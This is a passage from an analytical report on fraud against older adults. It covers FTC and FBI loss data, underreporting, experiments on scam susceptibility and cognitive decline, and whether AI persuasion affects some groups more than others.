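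Well-run panels also supply people who pay attention. In the study that Prolific funded, companies that manage their own panels delivered better human data than marketplaces on nearly every measure, a difference several times larger than the effect of AI agents. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, puts the cost of a good-quality respondent at $8.26 on such panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. These are a vendor's figures, but researchers don't need independent confirmation of them to know that cheap respondents save no money if their answers are useless.

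Panels have reproduced many average effects from other samples, including some known effects of ageing. *Age-Related Slowing in Online Samples* tested MTurk workers up to at least age 70. Older workers responded more slowly even after practice, and their speed had declined more on visual and spatial tasks than on verbal ones, as in the laboratory. But a sample can show the usual differences between young and old even if everyone in it is sharper than average for their age.

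## Who loses money to fraud, and how much?

Leaving people out of an experiment distorts an estimate of fraud risk most when those people suffer a large share of the fraud. In American complaint data, people over 60 report losing money slightly less often than younger adults, but their losses are much larger. The typical victim also varies with the type of scam. Older people file nearly half of the complaints about fake technical support but only a tenth of those about extortion.

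Two American agencies provide most of the figures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, reports to Congress each year on fraud against people aged 60 and over. Its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) covers complaints from 2024, and a newer edition, published in October 2026, covers 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* also breaks down complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) by age. Older people reported losing about $3 billion in 2025 in the FTC's data and $7.7 billion in the FBI's. Both databases are self-selected samples, like online panels, because people decide for themselves whether and where to complain.

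### Fewer losses, but larger ones

People over 60 were 14% less likely than adults aged 18 to 59 to report losing money to fraud in 2025, allowing for the size of the two groups (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*). The FTC also found that older adults were less likely to report losses in 2024 and in previous years. The comparison excludes many reports because giving an age is optional, and only about 46% of the 2025 fraud reports included one (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

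The table compares the two editions.

| People aged 60 and over | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a loss | 109,580 | about 123,000 |
| Total reported losses | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Median loss | $900 | about $900 |
| Median loss from age 80 | $1,650 | $2,000 |
| Losses above $100,000, as a share of loss reports | 5% | 6% |
| Losses above $100,000, as a share of the money | 68% | 70% |

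Half of the older people who reported a loss in 2025 lost about $900 or less, but the average loss was about $24,000. A small number of very large losses account for this gap and for most of the recent growth in losses. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older people reporting a loss under $10,000 rose by 39%, while the number reporting one above $100,000 rose by 351%. In 2025, according to Almazora, older people reported six-figure losses at more than double the rate of younger adults.

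Older people can lose more partly because they have more money. A 25-year-old with $5,000 in the bank can't hand over $100,000 of savings, however convincing the caller. Baby boomers, now between 62 and 80, hold about half of US wealth, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). AARP, an American organisation for older people, cites FTC data for 2024 in which the median loss was about $417 for people in their 20s and $1,000 for those in their 70s.

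The FBI's figures on cryptocurrency investment fraud show that losses rise gradually with age. Dividing the losses by the number of complaints gives an average of about $25,000 for people in their 20s, $48,000 in their 30s, $86,000 in their 40s, $140,000 in their 50s and $202,000 from 60 onwards. We would expect this pattern if fraudsters simply took whatever savings people had built up. The figures don't rule out that judgement also worsens at some point, because the FBI groups everyone aged 60 and over together.

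Persuasion experiments that give every participant the same £1 bonus to risk can measure how often people comply, but not how much they would lose. For older people, most of the damage comes from the size of the loss.

### Different scams, different victims

The next table gives older people's share of the complaints the FBI received in 2025 and of the money lost. About a fifth of complainants gave no age, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

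| Type of fraud or crime | Share of complaints from people aged 60 and over | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance | 50% | 70% |
| Technical and customer support | 45% | 49% |
| Romance and confidence | 44% | 63% |
| Government impersonation | 27% | 52% |
| Investment | 23% | 41% |
| Employment | 12% | 22% |
| Extortion | 10% | 44% |
| All complaints | 20% | 37% |

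The FTC's comparisons, which adjust for the size of each age group, show a similar pattern. In 2024, people over 60 were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a technical support scam, in which someone pretends to fix a computer, and nearly three times as likely to report losing money to a prize or lottery scam. In 2025 these ratios were lower, at about 4.2 and 2.1, according to Almazora, while the ratio for romance scams rose from about 1.4 to 1.5.

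In the FTC's 2024 data, however, older people were much less likely than younger ones to report losing money to online shopping fraud, investment scams or job scams. Investment scams still took more money from older people than any other type of scam, because the individual losses were so large. Similarly, the FBI received 22,061 reports of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate pictures, from people in their 20s and 6,121 from people over 60, but the older group lost twice as much money in total.

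Some of the most expensive scams work on careful people. A caller claims that criminals have got into someone's bank account and that the money will be safe only if the owner moves it, by wire transfer or through a bitcoin machine. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) describes this as turning older people's vigilance about their money against them. A person who would never buy a dubious share might still empty a pension account to protect the money in it. That person would probably look hard to persuade in a laboratory investment task.

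Losses also vary with how scammers reach people. In 2025, older people lost a median of $3,000 to scams that began with a phone call and $599 to those that began on social media. Calls were also the most common starting point for people over 80. The large trials of AI persuasion use typed conversations, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to a voice.

Victims' ages vary with the type of scam, and so do their other characteristics. Kadoya, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is Next?*, surveyed 11,218 people in Japan about three kinds of fraud. In refund fraud, a caller posing as an official offers a refund, then guides the person through a cash machine transfer that actually sends money out. Its victims tended to be older people with savings but lower incomes. Men, married people and people unhappy with their finances were more likely to report fictitious billing, a demand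 for payment for something they never agreed to buy. Less anxious people were more likely to report loan guarantee fraud, in which the victim pays a fee or gives away bank details to secure a loan.

Lonely people were more likely to report each of the three types of fraud, as were people who lived with family, although victims are usually pictured as living alone. People with low financial literacy were more likely to report fictitious billing and loan guarantee fraud. Kadoya and colleagues measured literacy with three questions much like those in the DeepMind finance task.

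### Do investment victims know less about money?

The evidence is mixed on whether people who understand investments avoid investment fraud. Kadoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which victims of investment fraud were better educated and more financially literate than victims of lottery fraud. They also cite a study in which investment fraud victims had higher incomes than lottery fraud victims and were more often men.

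*Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* (Bar Lev, Maha and Topliceanu, 2022) found that researchers disagree about whether financial knowledge protects people from fraud. Several studies link low financial knowledge to a greater chance of being defrauded, and in one set of interviews almost 75% of victims knew little about investing. But another study found that victims of investment fraud were more financially literate than the general public, and some researchers think that people who know the field become less cautious.

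These findings may be compatible, because they rest on different comparisons. People without savings have little reason to look at investment offers, and fraudsters have little reason to send them any. People with savings are probably better educated on average. Victims could therefore know more about money than the public and still know less than other investors who received the same offer. Researchers would have to compare people who accepted an offer with people who turned it down to find out whether knowledge protects them.

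Bar Lev and colleagues also describe interviews with 31 victims of investment fraud. Many had tried to check the offer by looking for information and consulting experts, friends or relatives, but what they found was inconclusive or even made the scheme look legitimate. The interviewers concluded that the victims had decided rationally, given what they knew at the time. Their experience suggests that being able to look things up makes people safer outside the laboratory only if the fraudster hasn't prepared for it, and generative AI makes fake websites and reviews easier to produce.

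### What the complaints show about AI

The FTC's new edition contains no data on scams that use AI, as Novak notes. The FBI began counting AI-related complaints in 2025 and received 22,364, with losses of $893 million. People over 60 filed 3,143 of these complaints (14%) but accounted for $352 million of the losses (39%). They lost about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else.

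Across all crimes, older people filed 20% of complaints and bore 37% of losses. Their share of the AI complaints was smaller, and their share of the AI losses was almost the same. So there is no sign in the FBI's data that AI has shifted losses towards older people. Criminals may use AI more against the young, or older victims may be less likely to notice or mention its use.

Investment scams made up at least $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities endorse a scheme. Victims attributed only a little over $5 million in losses to distress calls, such as those that clone the voice of a grandchild in trouble, although these calls get more attention in the press.

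All of these figures depend on what victims noticed. The FBI argues that many don't realise AI was involved, because only $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses had a reported link to AI. That gap isn't proof, since plenty of investment fraud may involve no AI. But a victim who spent weeks exchanging messages with a friendly adviser would usually have no way of knowing who or what wrote them, so the FBI is probably right that its count is too low. There may also be errors in the other direction, since a complaint might mention AI only because the fraudster was advertising an AI trading program.

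### Losses that nobody reports

In FTC surveys, only 4.8% of fraud victims said they had reported it to a government body or to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Most of the losses in those surveys were small. In 2017 the median was $100, and three quarters of victims who gave an amount had lost $250 or less. The median loss among people who complained in 2024 was $497, so complaints probably overrepresent people with larger losses.

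Devesh Raval, an FTC economist, measured how often victims complain without relying on their memories. For nine of the agency's cases against companies, Raval searched the complaints database for the customers who appeared in the case records. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

The FTC uses these rates to estimate the true cost of fraud. For 2024, complainants of all ages reported $154 million in losses of under $1,000, which at a reporting rate of 2.0% implies $7.7 billion in such losses. They also reported $12.6 billion in losses of $1,000 or more, which at a rate of 6.7% implies about $188 billion. The sum is $195.9 billion, of which the FTC attributes $81.5 billion to people over 60.

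A second estimate uses the same rates for losses below $10,000 but assumes that everyone who lost more than that reported it. This lowers the total to $31.3 billion, including $10.1 billion for older people.

The whole difference between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion comes from assumptions about how many large losses go unreported. On the FTC's assumptions about age, older people's reported losses of $10,000 or more came to about $5.1 billion. If every victim complained, that is the true figure, and if only 6.7% did, the true figure is about $76 billion. Neither assumption is very plausible. Someone who has lost a house has more reason to call the authorities than someone who has lost $2,000, but some people who lose everything are too ashamed to tell anyone. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so nobody has measured how often victims of such large losses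 complain. With the 2025 data, the FTC's range widened to $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, according to Rijo.

The comparison between age groups depends on whether older and younger victims are equally likely to complain. Raval's rates, as the FTC presents them, don't distinguish by age. If older victims were just 14% less likely than younger ones to complain, the two groups would lose money equally often. Older people's real advantage would be larger than the apparent 14% if older victims were more likely to complain.

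About 74% of older people's fraud reports in 2024 involved no loss, and they filed such reports at a much higher rate than younger adults. The FTC suggests that they may be better at avoiding losses, more inclined to report a failed attempt, or both. But when the agency made its reporting website easier to use, older people's share of reports rose more than any other age group's. The inconvenient old site may have discouraged them from reporting, or they may have left their age blank more often when using it.

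Some older victims appear in the data only because someone else reported the fraud. In 2024, a relative, carer or other person filed about 16% of the reports for people over 80, compared with 2% to 4% for most younger groups. The median loss in these reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for all reported losses at that age. Families may be more likely to notice a large loss, or to act on it. Victims who don't understand what has happened, perhaps because of dementia, will probably never appear in the figures if nobody else checks their bank statements.

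Surveys of the general population avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who never complained. In the Japanese survey by Kadoya and colleagues, 558 people, or 4.97%, had experienced at least one of the three types of fraud in the previous three years. But this figure measures exposure as much as susceptibility, because it includes people who avoided any damage. Someone who recognised a fake invoice and threw it away could count as a victim. The survey also took place online, and the average age was 47.6, so it has some of the same gaps as the panels in AI research. Surveys also cannot count people who still believe that their fraudulent investment is real.

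### Are older people easier to defraud?

Ross, Grossmann and Schryer reviewed the research in 2014 and argued that there was no compelling evidence that older adults are disproportionately victims of consumer fraud. Memory and reasoning may decline with age, but older people also have more experience, and they may shop differently and take fewer risks. FTC data support their argument. In both 2024 and 2025, older people reported losing money to fraud less often than younger adults, even though public campaigns and news stories tend to present them as its natural victims.

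Other researchers still think that age makes people vulnerable. Shao and colleagues, as summarised by Kadoya and colleagues, attribute fraud against older people to weaker cognitive ability, changes in emotion and motivation, excessive trust, isolation and a lack of information. Each of these could make a person easier to deceive, but they are meant to explain why older people are defrauded more often, and Ross, Grossmann and Schryer dispute that this happens.

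The overall rate combines very different scams. People of all ages lose money most often to online shopping fraud, but older people are much less likely than younger people to report losing money to it, perhaps because they buy less online. This lowers their overall rate but doesn't show that they are better at spotting a fake shop. Older people report losing money to technical support and prize scams at several times the rate of younger people, but this too might reflect greater exposure. Scammers may call more older people because they expect them to be at home, have savings and answer the phone.

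Larger losses also don't show that older people are more susceptible. Someone who sends a fraudster $200,000 may have been richer than someone who sends $2,000, but no easier to convince. Large losses are a good reason for banks and regulators to concentrate on older customers, but researchers can't infer from them whether a 75-year-old is more likely than a 35-year-old to believe a chatbot.

The evidence therefore favours Ross, Grossmann and Schryer on how often people lose money, at least for people over 60 as a group. The evidence is much weaker for the oldest people, whose losses may be the least likely to appear in the complaint figures unless a relative intervenes. A low average rate for everyone over 60 could also hide a high rate among the minority with cognitive impairment, since most people in their 60s are in good cognitive health and far outnumber those in their late 80s. The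 complaint forms have a field for the victim's age, but the FTC and FBI figures contain no measure of memory or judgement.

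## How does cognitive decline change susceptibility to scams?

The complaint figures don't measure memory or judgement. Researchers at Rush University in Chicago had been testing both every year in a large group of older people, and in 2021 they tried a fake scam on the group. Overall, people with dementia, meaning cognitive decline severe enough to interfere with daily life, complied about as often as everyone else. Fewer of them came to the phone, but those who did were much more likely to go along with the caller.

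### A fake government agency

The experiment appears in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023). The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and used its name to contact 644 members of the Rush Memory and Aging Project, which follows older people in the Chicago area. Their average age was 85.6, and they averaged 16 years of education. More than three quarters were women, and 92% were white. They had agreed to yearly clinical evaluations, but not to this deception.

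The researchers sent everyone two letters about a possible breach of their Social Security and Medicare records (the American state pension and health insurance for older people). The letters asked them to confirm their details by phone or on a website. A live agent also made up to two calls to each person, mentioned suspicious activity on the account and asked whether they had authorised it.

Of the 644 participants, 441 (68.5%) neither answered the phone nor called the number in the letter. Another 97 (15.1%) spoke to the agent but expressed scepticism, for instance by asking what the task force was, and gave no personal information. The remaining 106 (16.4%) complied, meaning they raised no doubts, confirmed that they hadn't changed their account details, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Nearly three quarters of them gave some personal information. Close to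 5% of all participants gave the four digits.

This is a broad definition of compliance. A sensible person might also tell a real agency that they hadn't changed their address, and no control group received a genuine call, so we can't tell how much of the 16.4% was gullibility and how much was ordinary cooperation with officials. On the other hand, the agency's name was unfamiliar and the agent applied no pressure. Yu and colleagues think a real fraudster would have done better.

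Email got a much weaker response. Of the 223 people who also received the message by email, 143 opened it and only eight (under 4%) clicked the link. The comparison with the phone calls is rough, because clicking a link differs from giving information. The researchers also counted 246 visits to the website but could identify only 20 of the visitors, so some people who never spoke to the agent may have responded online. Still, a study that used only email would probably have greatly underestimated how susceptible these participants were.

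### Fewer conversations, less resistance

Yu and colleagues report how many people with dementia fell into each group. Subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for everyone else.

| | People with dementia | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 82 | 562 |
| Spoke to the agent | 19 (23%) | 184 (33%) |
| Were sceptical | 4 | 93 |
| Complied | 15 | 91 |
| Complied, as a share of those contacted | 18% | 16% |
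| Complied, as a share of those who spoke to the agent | 79% | 49% |

Dementia seems to make almost no difference to the compliance rate among everyone contacted, but it makes a large difference among those who had a conversation. People with dementia were less exposed and more susceptible, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. If the agent had got through to them as often as to the others, and 79% of those reached had still complied, their overall compliance rate would have been about 26% instead of 18%.

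A survey of fraud victims measures something like the 18% and 16%, because it counts only people whom fraudsters both reached and convinced. A persuasion experiment that guarantees every participant a conversation measures something closer to the 79% and 49%. The same group can therefore look ordinary in the first kind of study and highly vulnerable in the second.

The 79% figure comes from only 19 people, 15 of whom complied, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 54% and 94%. The people who came to the phone were also not a random sample. People with dementia who still answer their own calls may be less impaired than those who don't, or they may not live with anyone who screens their calls. The 63 people the agent never spoke to might have been even easier to convince, or they might have been unable to follow the conversation. Yu and colleagues suggest that severe impairment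 may leave people unable to respond to any approach, honest or not.

The low exposure may not last, either. The agent gave up after two attempts, but a fraudster with automated calling could keep ringing for weeks.

Most of the people who complied, 91 of 106, did not have dementia. Some of the 91 probably had mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves people largely independent in daily life, but the published table doesn't separate them from people in good cognitive health.

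The groups were similar in age, averaging 85.5 among people who never spoke to the agent, 85.8 among the sceptics and 86.2 among those who complied. Nearly everyone was old, so we can learn little from this about whether an 85-year-old is easier to fool than a 35-year-old. Loneliness did not differ between the groups either, although lonely people were more likely to report fraud in the Japanese survey by Kadoya and colleagues.

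The groups did not clearly differ in how many people reported past fraud either. About 13% of the sceptics said they had been victims before, compared with 7% of those who complied, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of the sceptics may have learned from experience, and some of those who complied may never have noticed an earlier fraud. Researchers who recruit known fraud victims won't necessarily find the people most likely to comply next time.

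The groups did differ in knowledge. The sceptics answered 80% of the financial literacy questions correctly, while those who complied answered 73% correctly. People who complied also did worst on a short questionnaire about scam awareness. When the researchers excluded everyone with dementia, the gap in scam awareness remained, but the differences in financial literacy and cognition were no longer statistically significant.

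### Years before a diagnosis

Judgement about scams seems to weaken well before a doctor would diagnose dementia. In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2012) studied 420 members of the same Chicago cohort, none of whom had dementia. Participants had taken yearly cognitive tests for an average of 5.5 years, so the researchers could estimate how fast each person was declining. The researchers then asked them how much they agreed with five statements, including one about always feeling they have to answer the phone.

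People whose cognition had declined faster gave answers that suggested greater susceptibility, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and starting level of cognition. The pattern held among the 334 people without even mild cognitive impairment. The effect was small. Declining one standard deviation faster than average had about the same effect as being five years older, and each year of age added only about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, so the difference was about a tenth of a point.

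The paper's title calls poor decisions a consequence of cognitive decline. The decline came before the researchers measured susceptibility, but they measured it only once, so they couldn't observe whether it rose in the same person. The questionnaire also mixes exposure with susceptibility, because people who answer every call give scammers more chances regardless of what they then say.

Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* summarises a later study of the same cohort, in which Boyle and colleagues (2019) followed 935 people who were free of dementia when they answered the scam questionnaire. Over about six years, 152 developed Alzheimer's dementia and another 255 developed mild cognitive impairment. People with low scam awareness at the start had twice the risk of those with high awareness. The Lincoln Daily News (2019) reports smaller increases in risk, 56%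 for Alzheimer's and 47% for mild impairment, probably because these are the increases for each point on the scale. Among the 264 participants who died during the study, those with lower scam awareness had more of the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's disease.

According to a 2023 review, *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, these associations persisted after researchers adjusted for overall cognitive function. The scam questions therefore seem to pick up something that ordinary tests of memory and thinking miss. If so, a researcher who screened participants with a standard cognitive test would include many of these people as healthy.

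A more recent study of 1,092 people from an ageing cohort is consistent with this. Boyle, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, found that people with high susceptibility to scams developed dementia at an average age of 90.9, compared with 98.2 for those with low susceptibility.

As 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* points out, nobody had checked whether the 2019 study's questionnaire predicted real victimisation, which is an obvious weakness. The experiment with the fake government agency partly fills that gap, since the people who complied with the agent had the lowest scam awareness. The questionnaire still can't diagnose dementia. Boyle told the Associated Press (2019) that mistakes in complex decisions don't necessarily mean a person will develop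 it.

Credit records offer a measure that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2021) linked credit files to health insurance claims for 81,364 older Americans who lived alone. Six years before their diagnosis, 7.7% of people who later developed dementia were at least 30 days late with a payment, compared with 7.3% of similar people who never received a diagnosis. Two and a half years before diagnosis, they also became more likely to have very low credit scores. The researchers found no such early pattern before arthritis, glaucoma or hip fractures, so poor health in general doesn't explain the difference.

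The early gap is four people in a thousand. Quarterly figures from the Federal Reserve (2020) show it growing to 0.6 percentage points one year before diagnosis, 0.9 at diagnosis and 1.4 nine months later. It then narrows, perhaps because relatives take over the bills.

These figures may be too low. *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with 2.4 million people and matched the two sets of records by Social Security number. The earlier study had to match them by details such as date of birth and neighbourhood, which probably paired some people with a stranger's credit file and so understated the difference. The 2025 study found that missed payments were 1.5 percentage points more common one year before diagnosis than they would otherwise have been, an increase of nearly 20%. Among people living alone, its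 estimates for the years before diagnosis were two to three times as large as those of the earlier study, and living with a partner gave only partial protection.

Forgetting to pay a credit card bill is different from being deceived, and credit files can't show how many of the missed payments followed a fraud. The files do show that many people manage their own money for years while their ability to do so declines. People may continue even after a diagnosis. Nicholas and colleagues cite research on couples which found that 80% of the main financial decision-makers kept that role after a decline consistent with dementia.

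### Does worse impairment make people safer?

A study in Kyoto seems to contradict the Chicago results. In *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021) interviewed 101 older people, 50 with some cognitive decline and 51 without. Participants rated how far statements such as "I am interested in tempting offers" applied to them. The two groups' average scores were almost the same, 4.9 and 4.6 out of 18. But within the impaired group, people with worse cognition rated themselves as less vulnerable, by about 1.6 points for every ten points worse they did on the 70-point cognitive test.

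Ueno and colleagues conclude that mild decline raises vulnerability, while moderate or severe decline lowers it because people can no longer follow what the scammer is saying. Their data only weakly support this. The impaired group didn't score higher than the unimpaired group, as it should have if mild decline were a strong risk factor. The impaired group also included only people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, so the study can't show what happens when impairment is severe. The researchers selected their predictors from 20 candidates using data from 50 people, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also dropped three of their nine statements because answers to the full set were inconsistent.

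Another problem is that the study asked people to judge their own vulnerability, and dementia often damages that ability. *Diminished awareness, rather than hyperawareness, is more indicative for the progression* (Incesoy and Düzel, 2025) notes that people with Alzheimer's dementia are frequently unaware of their deficits, whereas people with mild impairment may be either more or less aware of their decline than their condition warrants. Suppose two people are equally easy to deceive, but one has mild impairment and admits to being swayed by flattery, while the other has dementia and, unaware of any decline, denies it. The person with dementia would look less vulnerable on the questionnaire. A loss of insight could therefore produce the whole Kyoto result even if susceptibility kept rising with impairment.

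There is some direct evidence that self-ratings miss what other people notice. *Practical judgment in aging* (Sergeyev, Heller-Wight et al., 2026) compared 30 cognitively healthy older people, 33 who felt their memory was getting worse but tested normally, and 30 with mild cognitive impairment. The three groups rated their own susceptibility to scams almost identically. But on a scale of vulnerability to exploitation, their relatives and friends gave average scores of 3.3 to the healthy group, 7.1 to those who felt they were declining and 6.5 to those with mild impairment. Only the difference between the first two scores was statistically significant. Relatives can also be wrong, because someone who has heard a spouse complain about memory problems may start to notice mistakes they would otherwise have overlooked.

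Self-ratings still have some value. The people in the Chicago questionnaire studies did not have dementia, so most of them could probably describe themselves fairly accurately. But the method becomes less reliable as impairment gets worse. A systematic review, *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment*, covers 11 studies of whether patients unaware of their impairment are more likely to develop dementia. Six found a link. If those six are right, self-ratings fail most often among people whose condition is about to worsen.

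Sergeyev and colleagues suggest that vulnerability follows an inverted U, rising with mild impairment and then falling as people lose their independence and have less contact with strangers. The Chicago experiment partly fits this idea. The agent spoke to a smaller share of the people with dementia, but those it did speak to were less likely to resist. The number of victims could therefore fall in the later stages of dementia because fewer scam attempts reach people, even if susceptibility stays high. Finding out whether susceptibility itself ever falls would require an experiment on severely impaired people.

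### Ageing without impairment

Most older people have neither dementia nor mild cognitive impairment. Researchers still disagreed about whether age alone makes people easier to defraud when Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) reviewed the question in *Age differences in trust and fraud*. Some of the clearest tests have used phishing emails, which are designed to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information.

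Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, sent 60 fake phishing emails over 30 days to each of 182 people aged 18 to 90. The participants had agreed to join a study but didn't know the emails were coming. Everyone over 55 had passed a screening test for normal cognition. Later, in the laboratory, participants rated how suspicious 40 emails looked, half of which were genuine. Older people were more likely to respond to the fake emails at home and less able to tell real emails from fraudulent ones in the laboratory.

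The home measure is fairly crude. Participants got one point for opening at least one of the 60 emails, one for clicking at least one link and one for submitting information at least once. Someone who opens every email would score a point without being fooled. Results on the two tasks were weakly related (a correlation of 0.21 in size, where 1 would be a perfect match).

Susceptibility rose most with age among people who had both a weak working memory and a gene variant called APOE4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Among people without the variant, working memory made no difference to the effect of age. This would make sense if some apparently normal ageing is early disease in a minority of people. But only 46 participants, spread across the whole age range, carried the variant, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

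Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, found much less difference between young and old. They asked 106 students and 108 older adults (average age about 70) to sort emails into scams and legitimate messages. The students caught 74% of the scams and the older adults 73%. The older adults were slightly more suspicious of legitimate emails, correctly identifying 55% of them compared with 60% for the students.

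Alberts and colleagues also gave some participants interactive training in the signs of a scam. Afterwards, they caught 81% of scams, up from 70%, but recognised 46% of legitimate emails, down from 59%. They had become warier without getting better at telling the two apart. Someone who treats every email as a scam will never fall for one, but may ignore a real warning from their bank.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite one earlier study in which detection of phishing emails improved with age, and another in which young adults were more likely than older ones to give sensitive information to fraudulent websites. But the earlier experiments that sent fake emails to people who weren't expecting them consistently found older people more vulnerable. One possible explanation is that older people can recognise a scam when asked to look for one, but are less often on guard when nobody asks. If so,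 a laboratory test in which participants are told the purpose would make older people look less vulnerable than they are.

Recruitment may also explain part of the disagreement. Alberts and colleagues found their older participants on Prolific. If older Prolific members are as unusual for their age as the older MTurk workers studied by Ogletree and Katz, their performance may not be typical. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues recruited from the community, including senior citizen facilities. The effect of recruitment is hard to isolate because Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also required participants to use email regularly, and the young people in the Alberts study were all undergraduates at a selective university. Nobody has yet given the same test to older people from both Prolific and the community.

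### How many older people are impaired?

Estimates of cognitive impairment vary with the age range and the definition. *Methodological adaptations for applying the Harmonised Cognitive Assessment Protocol diagnostic algorithm* reports that 6.2% of a nationally representative sample of 1,037 people aged 65 and over in Northern Ireland had dementia and 15.8% had mild cognitive impairment. *Trends in prevalence, health disparities, and early detection of dementia* reports similar rates of 6.6% and 14.5% in the United States from 2006 to 2016, although its figures include people from age 55. Both conditions became slightly less common in the United States over that decade.

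Other American estimates are higher. Gresenz and colleagues estimate that more than 11% of people aged 65 and over have dementia, and Nicholas and colleagues put the figure at 14.7% for those over 70. In *Trajectories of late‐life job insecurity and labor force participation*, about 30% of 2,418 Americans met the criteria for one condition or the other in 2016. Roughly a fifth to a third of older people therefore have a measurable impairment, most of it mild, and the share with dementia rises steeply with age.

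At the Northern Irish rates, a sample with a dozen participants over 65, like that of *Train Yourself as an LLM*, would include two or three people with any cognitive impairment and probably at most one with dementia. The actual numbers are probably lower, because impaired people are unlikely to join panels and pass attention checks as often as everyone else. Even the Chicago cohort may include too few impaired people. The people whom the fake agency contacted were 85.6 years old on average, but only 12.7% had dementia, a smaller share than Nicholas and colleagues estimate for all Americans over 70.

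## Does AI influence some people more than others?

Leaving impaired people and most older people out of a sample would matter little if AI changed everyone's mind by about the same amount. When AI makes political arguments, its effect does seem to be nearly uniform. But a few small studies of older people give some reason to think that weaker cognition makes people easier to sway.

### Similar effects in different samples

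*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 pairs of survey experiments with 101,745 responses in total. Each pair was an experiment on a nationally representative American sample and a repeat of it on MTurk. Most of the national samples came from a panel that recruits people by random telephone number or address and gives internet access to those who lack it. The experiments mainly tested how information and arguments affect social and political attitudes.

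Researchers already knew that the average effects in such pairs tend to be similar, but Coppock and colleagues wanted to know why. The treatments might have affected nearly everyone alike, or they might have affected people differently but in ways unrelated to who joins MTurk. In the second case, the match would be partly luck and could fail for a treatment that works best on the kind of person who never joins. The researchers divided participants by age, education, sex, race, ideology and party, and estimated the effect in each group.

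The two samples gave significantly different estimates in 59 of 393 comparisons. That is 15%, about three times what chance alone would produce, so the samples were not interchangeable. But a treatment never had significant effects in opposite directions in the two samples. The match was also at least as good for older people as for younger ones. Among people over 60, each extra point of effect on MTurk went with about 0.95 extra points in the national sample, compared with 0.82 among people under 40. (The figure for the over-60s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.29.)

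Within each study, the effect on most groups was close to the overall average. The groups that seemed to respond most strongly in the national sample were usually not the groups that responded most strongly on MTurk, which suggests that most of the apparent differences were noise. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the treatments affected people similarly. They also recommend being more suspicious of claims that a treatment works better on one group than another, which applies to several of the findings below.

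Their evidence is weaker for people with impaired judgement. The oldest age group included everyone aged 60 and over, and none of the six characteristics measured memory or reasoning. If an argument moved 7% of this group by 30 points and the rest by 10, the average would be 11.4 points, which a study with a few hundred older participants could not distinguish from 10. Coppock and colleagues argue that a difference can't be large if detecting it takes a huge sample. This is a good argument about the average person over 60, but it doesn't rule out a large difference in a small minority.

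### Age, education and AI use in the large trials

The results of the large AI trials are mostly consistent with those of Coppock and colleagues. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues divided the audience into 49 groups based on 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The AI changed opinions significantly more than the human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups.

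Only two of the 14 characteristics clearly affected the size of the AI's lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people who started with relatively little sympathy for the position and 3.7 points among those with more, perhaps because people who already agree can't shift much further. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

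These figures describe the AI's lead over human persuaders, not its whole effect. If the AI moved older people by 20 points and humans moved them by 14, while the AI moved younger people by 10 and humans by 4, the lead would be 6 points in both groups, even though the AI moved older people twice as far. A steady lead is therefore good evidence that AI beats human persuaders with many kinds of audience, but weaker evidence that every audience is equally persuadable.

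In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers gave some chatbots information about the person they were talking to so that they could tailor their arguments. Some versions used only the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, while others also used details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. If a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old needed very different arguments, tailoring should have helped more. But the small gain doesn't show that they are equally easy to persuade, because tailoring also wouldn't help if the same argument worked best on everyone but was twice as effective on the 70-year-old.

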